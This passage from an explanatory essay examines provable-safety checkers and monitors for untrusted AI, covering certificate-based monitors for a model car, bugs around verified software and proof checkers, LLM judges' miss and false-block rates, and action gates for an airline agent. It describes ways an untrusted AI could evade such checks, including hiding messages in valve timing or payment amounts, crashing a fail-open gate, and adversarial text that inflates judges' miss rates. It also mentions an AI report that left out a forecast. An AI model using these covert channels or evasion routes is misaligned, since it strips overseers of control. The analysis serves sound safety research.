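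Their solution requires the untrusted controller to prove that the road is clear. The controller does the difficult work of separating snow from solid objects, then sends the monitor a *certificate* containing the proposed action and a selection of laser readings as evidence. The scanner signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but can't alter or invent them. Each reading shows that nothing stood between the scanner and the point that reflected the beam. The monitor only has to confirm that the readings cover the whole lane, far enough ahead, with no gap wider than a set limit.

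Chow and colleagues tested this on a model racing car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. When the controller correctly filtered out the confetti, enough readings remained to cover the lane, and the monitor let the car continue. They then made the controller misclassify the cables as snow. Removing those readings left a gap in the lane's coverage, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor for this test had 82 lines of code, and the controller had 2,231.

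The duty engineer could not tell from the AI's August report that a forecast was missing. The monitor can detect a missing laser reading because its designers worked out in advance what complete evidence would look like. The method works only where somebody can do that, and it is hard to imagine a certificate that a pedestrian won't step into the road.

Even for solid obstacles, the evidence has limits. With the settings in one example, the certificate rules out a car 96 metres ahead but not a motorcycle. It also doesn't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, because both leave the same hole in the evidence. Chow and colleagues also made a camera-based certificate for lane markings, which they consider less trustworthy because a painted line is a convention rather than a physical obstacle.

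The checker still depends on the sensors being accurate. A signature proves only that a reading came from the gauge, so the reading can still be wrong. At the reservoir, the AI could pass on a signed reading of 88 from a gauge that reads 10 units too low, and the checker would accept it. The signature should also cover the time of the reading, since otherwise the AI could submit last week's.

Adding a second gauge helps less than it seems to, because the same cause can make both gauges fail. If each gauge fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail together in one hour out of 100 million. But if a tenth of the failures come from ice, which always affects both, they will fail together in about one hour out of 100,000, a thousand times more often. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same objection to adding a second neural network for perception. Some scenes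 are hard to interpret, so two different networks may well fail on the same ones, and nobody has a practical way to show that they won't.

Another suggestion is to change the task so that the checker needs no AI. A driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track instead of sharing the road with cars and pedestrians. The checker would then need little more than the bus's position, but the bus could no longer go wherever its passengers want.

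### Faults found around verified software

Bugs like the one in the driver that repeated a command also occur in real software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs that keep data consistent across several computers, all with machine-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that ran the verification.

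The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although they looked for such bugs specifically. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs had clearly prevented them. The bugs that the researchers did find were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code around the protocols.

One of the three systems had a protocol that was designed and proved correct for a reliable network, but its servers used a type of connection that can deliver the same message twice. When that happened, a server applied an old update again and overwrote newer data.

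The specification bugs resemble the empty rule in the PocketFlow experiments. In one system, Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection. In another, a test of a client program could never fail because it checked a condition that was guaranteed to be true.

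Looking for such faults takes comparatively little effort. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of the tests deliberately remove features from a program to see whether verification then fails. Someone deploying a checker could do the same with the code that reads the gauge and drives the valve.

Developers can also write down what they have left unproved. *What the Proofs Assume* does this for seL4, an operating system kernel that is among the most thoroughly verified programs in use. The proof covers the kernel's C code and, on some types of processor, its machine code. It assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works as modeled and that nobody has tampered with it.

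Some of these assumptions are hard to meet. Devices such as network cards can often write directly to memory, bypassing the processor's protections, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. An operator who needs such a device must verify its driver too, or the proof no longer applies. The proof that secrets don't leak also doesn't cover timing, so it wouldn't rule out a message encoded in the times at which the reservoir's valve opens. seL4's developers say that mathematics can't absolutely guarantee how a physical machine will behave.

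Proofs have taken so much effort that nobody proves everything. Chow and colleagues report that about 10,000 lines of seL4 needed 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. AI is now reducing that effort, but it is also making the remaining faults easier to find.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes an experiment from April 2026 in which both effects appear. Ten AI agents had written a file compression program and proved in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation so they wouldn't discourage the tester, then had a Claude agent attack the remaining code. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program on 105.8 million test inputs. It found no memory errors in the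 verified code, but it found one in the software that runs every Lean program. It also found a way to crash the part of the compression program that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

The proof checker can also be faulty. In notes for a September release, Lean (2026) describes three faults, now fixed, that could have let someone get a proof of a false statement accepted. A proof of one false statement can be used to prove anything, including that an action is safe. A researcher at OpenAI found all three faults using the company's internal models. Each required a deliberately constructed input, so users were unlikely to trigger one by accident. According to the notes, the faults matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source.

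Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on proofs from an untrusted source, the AI, which supplies one with every action. Using two independent proof checkers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. One of the September faults also affected nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs. In July, Lean (2026) had fixed an earlier fault that nanoda didn't share, but nanoda had a different fault, and a researcher showed that one proof could exploit both. A checker like PocketFlow's is less exposed because its proof is finished before the wrapped model starts work, though its operator still has to consider which models wrote that proof.

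Proofs are still worth having. In the two studies that attacked verified programs, the proved code held up, and the search for faults could concentrate on what surrounded it. But the code around a checker now has to withstand the kind of testing that Claude did overnight, and a wrapped model might be able to do that testing itself.

### Whether a world model can be accurate enough

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have a more general doubt, which better software wouldn't settle:

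1. A proof is about symbols, so a proof about the world is really a proof about a model of it.
2. The most serious threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely.
3. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the present state, and for a brain or a society nobody can collect them.

They conclude that a proof can at best cover rough approximations of these threats, over short periods.

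The main reply is that a model doesn't have to be precise to be useful. A sound overapproximation of the river needs only an upper limit on the inflow, not a forecast. Likewise, it is enough to establish that the level is no higher than 88, without measuring it to the millimetre.

Defenders also choose narrower questions. Deciding whether an arbitrary DNA sequence could harm people might require simulating the human body, so defenders can instead check whether it contains a sequence from a list of known pathogens, which requires only a comparison. This answers the second premise, but a capable model might design a harmful sequence that isn't on the list. The proof would then still hold, but the specification would have failed to capture the harm.

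A sound model always exists, because a model in which anything may happen is sound. The difficulty is finding one that rules out enough outcomes for the checker to permit some actions. Engineers can often do this for rivers, power grids and file systems, but not for the duty engineer's mind, as the attempt to allow for every response showed. The critics seem to be right about that case.

The critics are also right that soundness is a claim about the world. The inflow limit of 6 units might come from fifty years of records, and next spring's snowmelt could exceed it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models can be wrong, and they propose a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted and hands control to the fallback if the two disagree. The guarantee was always conditional on the inflow limit, and the monitor tests whether that limit still holds. It is therefore useful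 even if the guarantee is real, although one critic objects that a real guarantee would make it pointless.

### When detection comes too late

Such a monitor helps only if the system has enough room left when the alarm sounds. Suppose the river brings 10 units an hour for two hours and then returns to 6. The AI will keep the valve closed for as long as the checker allows, which is up to level 88.

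If the water starts at 78, it reaches 88 after the first hour. A rise of 10 with the valve closed is impossible under the model, so the monitor raises the alarm and the fallback starts to open the valve. The water peaks at 98. Without the monitor, the AI would have kept the valve closed for another hour, and 4 units would have spilled.

If the water starts at 84, it reaches 94 after the first hour. The alarm sounds and the fallback responds as before, but the level would reach 102 in the next hour, and 4 units spill in total. In this flood, the alarm is too late from any starting level above 80. The monitor worked correctly each time, but the checker's recoverable region was computed for inflows of up to 6 units. To have time to react to errors in the model, an operator must keep a larger margin than the model requires and guess how large the errors might be.

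Some errors never trigger the alarm. Suppose the gauge sticks at 85. The model predicts a constant level whenever the inflow equals the release, which is 0 with the valve closed and 2, 4 or 6 units with it open. All of these inflows are within the limit, so the stuck reading never contradicts the model. If the river actually brings 1 unit an hour and the valve stays closed, the reservoir is full after 15 hours and then spills without a warning. Allowing a wide range of inflows makes the overapproximation sound, but it also makes the model harder to contradict. A separate flow meter on the river would expose the fault within an hour or so.

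A system can also detect a hazard without responding in time. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. Chow and colleagues note that the automatic emergency brakes in many ordinary cars may also act too late, because they respond only when a car ahead is already very close.

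A checker has to examine an irreversible action before it runs, because detecting the harm afterwards is too late. A monitor that detects a payment to the wrong account or a published secret can stop the next one, but it can't undo the first. The earlier check has to rely on a description of the action, and it works only if that description matches what the action will do.

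## How much useful work a strict checker still permits

Most of the repairs so far make the checker refuse more actions. Allowing for an hour's jam in the valve leaves the reservoir with 6 fewer units of storage. Setting the wording and timing of the scheduling assistant's emails in advance prevents it from using its judgement. The approval rules that caught most recorded attacks also flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect such losses to add up until the checker permits little useful work.

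Their objection is a dilemma. Call a harmful action that the checker permits a *miss*.

1. A checker that provably has no misses must refuse every action it can't prove harmless.
2. In any field rich enough to matter, nobody can prove most useful actions harmless.
3. So a checker with a proof blocks most useful work, and a checker that permits most useful work has no proof.

The first premise only states what it means to rely on proof. The second is a claim about particular fields, so it may be true of one and false of another.

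### Cars, and what counts as harm

In a dispute about the second premise, a defender of provable safety suggested letting an unverified neural network drive a car while a small verified program blocks any command that breaks the rules of safe driving. A critic replied that such a program would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or permit actions that nobody could prove safe.

Simple physics supports the critic. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. From 50 km/h it needs about 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian might step out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, the car is guaranteed to stop in time only if it is travelling at about 21 km/h or less. If the van is 2 metres ahead, the limit is about 10 km/h. A checker that ruled out every collision with a pedestrian would make the car crawl along any street with parked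 vehicles.

The defender offered a different guarantee. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by the Mobileye engineers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), sets out minimal requirements that every self-driving car should satisfy. Under these rules, the car must never be to blame for an accident. It has to keep its distance, respect right of way and take care where its view is limited, but it may assume that other people behave within reasonable bounds. The defender argued that most of these requirements amount to limits on speed and distance, which a simple program can check.

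Another critic objected that these rules describe a toy world, because the road may be slippery, the software may misread the layout of a junction, and real pedestrians don't follow the model. The defender had originally written that such cars would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After the criticism, the defender changed "have" to "cause" and added conditions about pedestrians and freak events. The defender also accepted a suggestion to speak of safety "modulo assumptions" and to measure progress by how far engineers can shorten the list of assumptions.

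So the defender avoided both false blocks and misses by covering less harm. The checker lets the car pass the van at 50 km/h and has no misses by its own specification, but the car can still kill a child who runs out in front of it. Human drivers work under a similar standard, so this may be a reasonable tradeoff. But we can learn little about a checker from a low rate of false blocks unless we also look at which harms its specification leaves out.

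A broader criticism is that advocates of guaranteed safety point to closed, well-understood fields when asked whether it is feasible, but to powerful general AI when asked why it matters. The critic who said this doesn't believe anyone can build a sound overapproximation that still permits useful actions, and wants a demonstration instead of more papers. Another critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such AI only for tasks they could verify formally.

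Defenders answer that many narrow applications could together be valuable, in power grids, supply chains and above all software security. They don't estimate what fraction of the value of unconstrained AI these would provide. Dalrymple's target for ARIA was more than 5 per cent, so he seems to have been prepared to lose much of that value.

One proposal from this side would have a DNA synthesiser refuse any sequence that codes for a protein able to help a virus enter human cells. Software would identify these proteins by modelling how each one interacts with the proteins on the cell surface. This errs on the side of safety, but it would also block some gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. The proposed remedy is to develop an antibody against each dangerous protein and refuse only the sequences for which nobody can find one. Its proposers admit that this is beyond present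 abilities.

### Programs that no checker can clear

Some false blocks are unavoidable even in theory. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a checker that reads a program written by an AI and decides whether to let it run. The checker enforces the rule "never open the safe", where opening the safe stands for any forbidden operation. It may clear a program only if the program has a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

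Like Ray's result on rules with counters, the proof relies on the fact that no general method can decide whether programs halt.

1. Take any program that tries to solve a puzzle and stops if it succeeds. Write a second program that runs the puzzle solver and opens the safe if the solver stops.
2. The second program is safe exactly when the solver runs forever.
3. Suppose that every safe program had a certificate and no unsafe program did. Anyone could then run the solver while searching through all possible certificates for the second program. Sooner or later, either the solver would stop or a certificate would turn up.
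4. This would settle whether the solver ever stops. The same method would work for every program, which is impossible.

A checker that never clears an unsafe program must fail to clear some safe ones. For example, a program could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It behaved well for a million steps in Pérez-Acle's tests, but only a proof of the conjecture could certify it.

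Running an unsafe program long enough always exposes it under this rule, so only safe programs are hard to confirm. Secrecy is harder to check. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and if one seems to have ended early, the program may only be slow. No method of checking evidence can confirm every program that keeps the secret, and none can confirm every program that leaks it.

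A time limit makes it possible for a checker to always be right, but checking can take a long time. If no program may run for more than T steps, the checker can run each one in a sandbox for T steps and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than this. A program can run a copy of the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the prediction, so the checker is wrong if it finishes early enough to leave the program time to act. Even for programs that use only 64 bits of memory, a checker that is always right may need on the order of 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take about 585 years at a billion steps a second.

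Pérez-Acle built these programs and tried them on eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program up to the full limit was always right. Each of the other seven, including one that ran programs for half the limit, was always wrong about the program written to defeat it.

Ordinary programs were much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, with 4 to 24 instructions each, and about 1.6 per cent of them were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, a test of 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent, and a test of 128 steps missed none. However many steps it ran, the test for the secrecy rule wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of the harmless programs of a given length. In the wrongly rejected cases Pérez-Acle examined, the program published the same endless report for both memos but at different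 speeds, so one copy was always ahead when the test stopped.

A checker doesn't have to classify every program. Let O be the programs that the operator needs to run and P all the safe ones. The checker needs a set A that contains all of O and nothing outside P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some such A has a membership test that always finishes. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the Linux kernel, admits a program only if it can prove the program safe, and it rejects some safe ones.

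A crude choice of A can reject many safe programs. The simplest choice is to admit only programs that contain no forbidden operation anywhere, even in parts that never run. Among all possible toy machines with three internal states, this rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones, but with five states it admitted only 47.3 per cent. The equivalent rule for secrecy is to admit only machines that publish nothing, and the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent.

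The wrapped model can reduce this waste by supplying evidence with its proposal, as the car's controller does with Chow and colleagues' certificates. A stronger model can find more proofs, so the same small checker can approve more of its work.

The impossibility theorem therefore supports the critics less than it seems to. It guarantees that some safe programs will never get a certificate, but the examples in the proof are odd, such as a program that opens a safe if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and few operators would need them. The theorem also applies only to clearing whole programs in advance, whereas the reservoir's checker checks one valve movement at a time and never has to predict everything the AI might do.

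### Rules that need a fallible judge

In practice, more false blocks come from rules that no program can evaluate exactly. One of Ray's examples is "never email personal data to anyone who isn't on the approved list". Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes a judge, usually a language model that scores the email, and the judge will make mistakes.

Suppose the judge's scores are distributed like this:

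| Score | Emails with personal data | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 25% |
| Low | 5% | 70% |

If the checker blocks only high-scoring emails, it misses 30 per cent of the harmful ones and blocks 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If it also blocks medium-scoring emails, it misses about 5 per cent of the harmful ones and blocks about 30 per cent of the harmless ones. To miss only 1 per cent, it must also block four-fifths of the low-scoring emails at random, which means blocking 86 per cent of all harmless emails.

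Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that no rule based on the same information can do better than this kind of trade. Adding more software around the judge helps only if it provides new information, such as whether the data is the recipient's own.

Longer runs force a checker to block more harmless actions, because the total risk of missing a harmful one grows with each attempt. If an agent could make 20 harmful attempts and the operator divides a 5 per cent limit on that total risk equally among them, the checker can miss only 0.25 per cent of them. In this example, it would then block 96.5 per cent of harmless emails.

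Ray tested 23 real judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were harmful. Ray used half of the instructions to set each judge's threshold, with a method that guarantees the miss rate will, on average, be no higher than a chosen target. At a target of 5 per cent, every judge had to block everything because the sample was too small. With at most 18 harmful examples in each half, the method can't certify a miss rate below 1 in 19, or 5.3 per cent, even for a judge that catches them all. At a target of 10 per cent, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1 per cent of the harmful instructions and blocked 78 per cent of the harmless ones. It saw only bare instructions, though, and a judge with the full context of a tool call might do better.

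### Why old logs mislead

An operator might estimate these rates by running a new checker over records of past runs. The estimates can be wrong because the agent in the records never had an action refused. Ray proves this using two agents with two actions each. Here is the proof with numbers filled in.

When nothing blocks them, both agents behave identically. Their first action is harmful half the time and their second is always harmless. The judge can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones, so preventing all harm requires blocking the first action every time. One agent then gives up and does something harmless. The other tries again, and its second attempt is harmful half the time, so the checker has to block that too. The checker wrongly blocks an average of 0.5 harmless actions per run for the agent that gives up and 1 for the agent that persists. Records made without the checker are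 the same for both agents, so no analysis of them could predict which average to expect.

Ray therefore ran a live agent 949 times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | none | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Strict judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Lenient judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The strict judge stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. The lenient judge barely reduced useful work, but its effect on attacks could have been due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient judge and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the 22 as evidence that a refusal can lead an agent to try something else that lets an attack succeed, though variation between runs may explain some of them.

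An adversary who can influence the text that the judge reads increases the risk further. Let η be the most that such an adversary can add to the miss rate at any one step. If the operator has set the threshold to keep the risk of a run below δ, the bound on that risk under attack becomes δ + Hη for a run of H steps. With δ at 5 per cent, H at 20 and η at only 2 per cent, the bound is 45 per cent. In Ray's experiment, a short addition to the text raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Increases that large would push the bound for 20 steps above 100 per cent, making it useless.

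The operator can compensate with a stricter threshold, but only if η is smaller than δ/H (0.25 per cent here) and somebody has verified that no adversary can do better. Nobody has such a verified figure for a language-model judge. If an adversary can give harmful emails any score that harmless ones get, the operator can avoid misses only by blocking every email.

### When blocking improves the work

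A checker can also make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline service desk whose software carries out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. An agent might cancel a ticket against the policy, receive no error and report success. In 78 per cent of the observed failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

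They added four *gates*, small programs that check a proposed change against the database and the policy before it takes effect. When a gate blocks a change, it returns the reason to the agent. With the gates, GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, completed 42.0 per cent of its tasks, up from 29.6. A second experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but nobody has repeated that test.

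Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. In one of these, the customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them did so at most once in 16, because the gate checks the database and doesn't rely on what the customer says. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted way to finish.

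The gates varied in quality. In the audited runs, the cancellation gate blocked 161 changes, all correctly, while the baggage gate blocked 42, only two of them correctly. The baggage gate was just as deterministic, but its author had got the rule wrong. Reddy and colleagues also tested gates in a simulated shop whose software already refuses forbidden changes. The success rate there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent with the gates, a difference that could be due to chance.

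These results don't refute the usefulness objection, because a benchmark that counts a forbidden cancellation as a failure will favor any checker that prevents one. They do show that how much a checker reduces usefulness depends on what the blocked actions would have achieved. Agents completed fewer tasks under the rules in FORGE, which often blocked steps the task needed, while the airline's cancellation gate blocked only steps that would have made the task fail.

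The airline gates were also built to catch honest mistakes. If a gate crashed, the system let the change through. This avoids false blocks, but a capable model could get a forbidden change through just by making the gate crash. A verified checker has to refuse by default, so its own faults will sometimes block legitimate work.

### From a valve to a conversation

The second premise of the objection becomes more plausible as the interface gets wider:

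| Interface | What a checker can judge exactly | What strictness costs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | Level, position, worst-case inflow | Some storage | A wrong gauge or inflow limit |
| Payments | Recipient, amount, totals, approvals | Delays and refused new recipients | Who is behind an account, what the user was talked into |
| Computer shell | Which files and addresses a program may reach | Network access and most shared files | What a permitted program's output will do later |
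| Conversation | Length, timing, fixed fields | Nearly all freedom to answer | Truth and influence |

At the reservoir, the checker can rule out dead ends and protect the village if the reservoir stores somewhat less water. It is harder to stop the AI from leaking information through the timing of the valve, because the AI can send a message whenever it has a choice between two safe movements. The checker could remove that choice by fixing one movement for every combination of water level and valve position, but then those fixed rules would control the dam and the AI would have nothing to do.

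Payments suit a strict checker nearly as well. The rules can be exact, and refusing a transfer usually leaves the money where it was. However, honest payments to strangers have to wait for approval. An AI could also hide a message in the pence of each transfer. Requiring every amount to match an invoice would prevent that, provided the AI doesn't write the invoices.

Pérez-Acle's theorem applies to a shell, which lets an agent run any command on a computer, because one permitted command can start any kind of program. An operator can restrict the program's surroundings instead of judging the program itself, by giving the agent a copy of the files and no network access. This sandbox closes most direct routes to harm, unless it has faults, and still allows a great deal of programming and analysis. It rules out work that needs live systems, such as repairing a running server. It also postpones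 part of the problem, since the agent's finished code will eventually run somewhere else with more access. At that point, the operator can require a proof for some code, but someone has to read or test the rest.

The alternative is to replace the shell with a list of typed commands, such as "restart this service" or "restore yesterday's backup". Each command that the operator can describe precisely makes the work more like the payment system. But the agent can no longer improvise, and that ability may be why the operator wanted a capable model.

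The critics' second premise is true of open conversation. A judge has to decide whether a paragraph is misleading, and will make errors at the rates Ray describes. The AI may also understand the reader better than the judge does. An operator could limit the output to one bit per question, but that would rule out open conversation.
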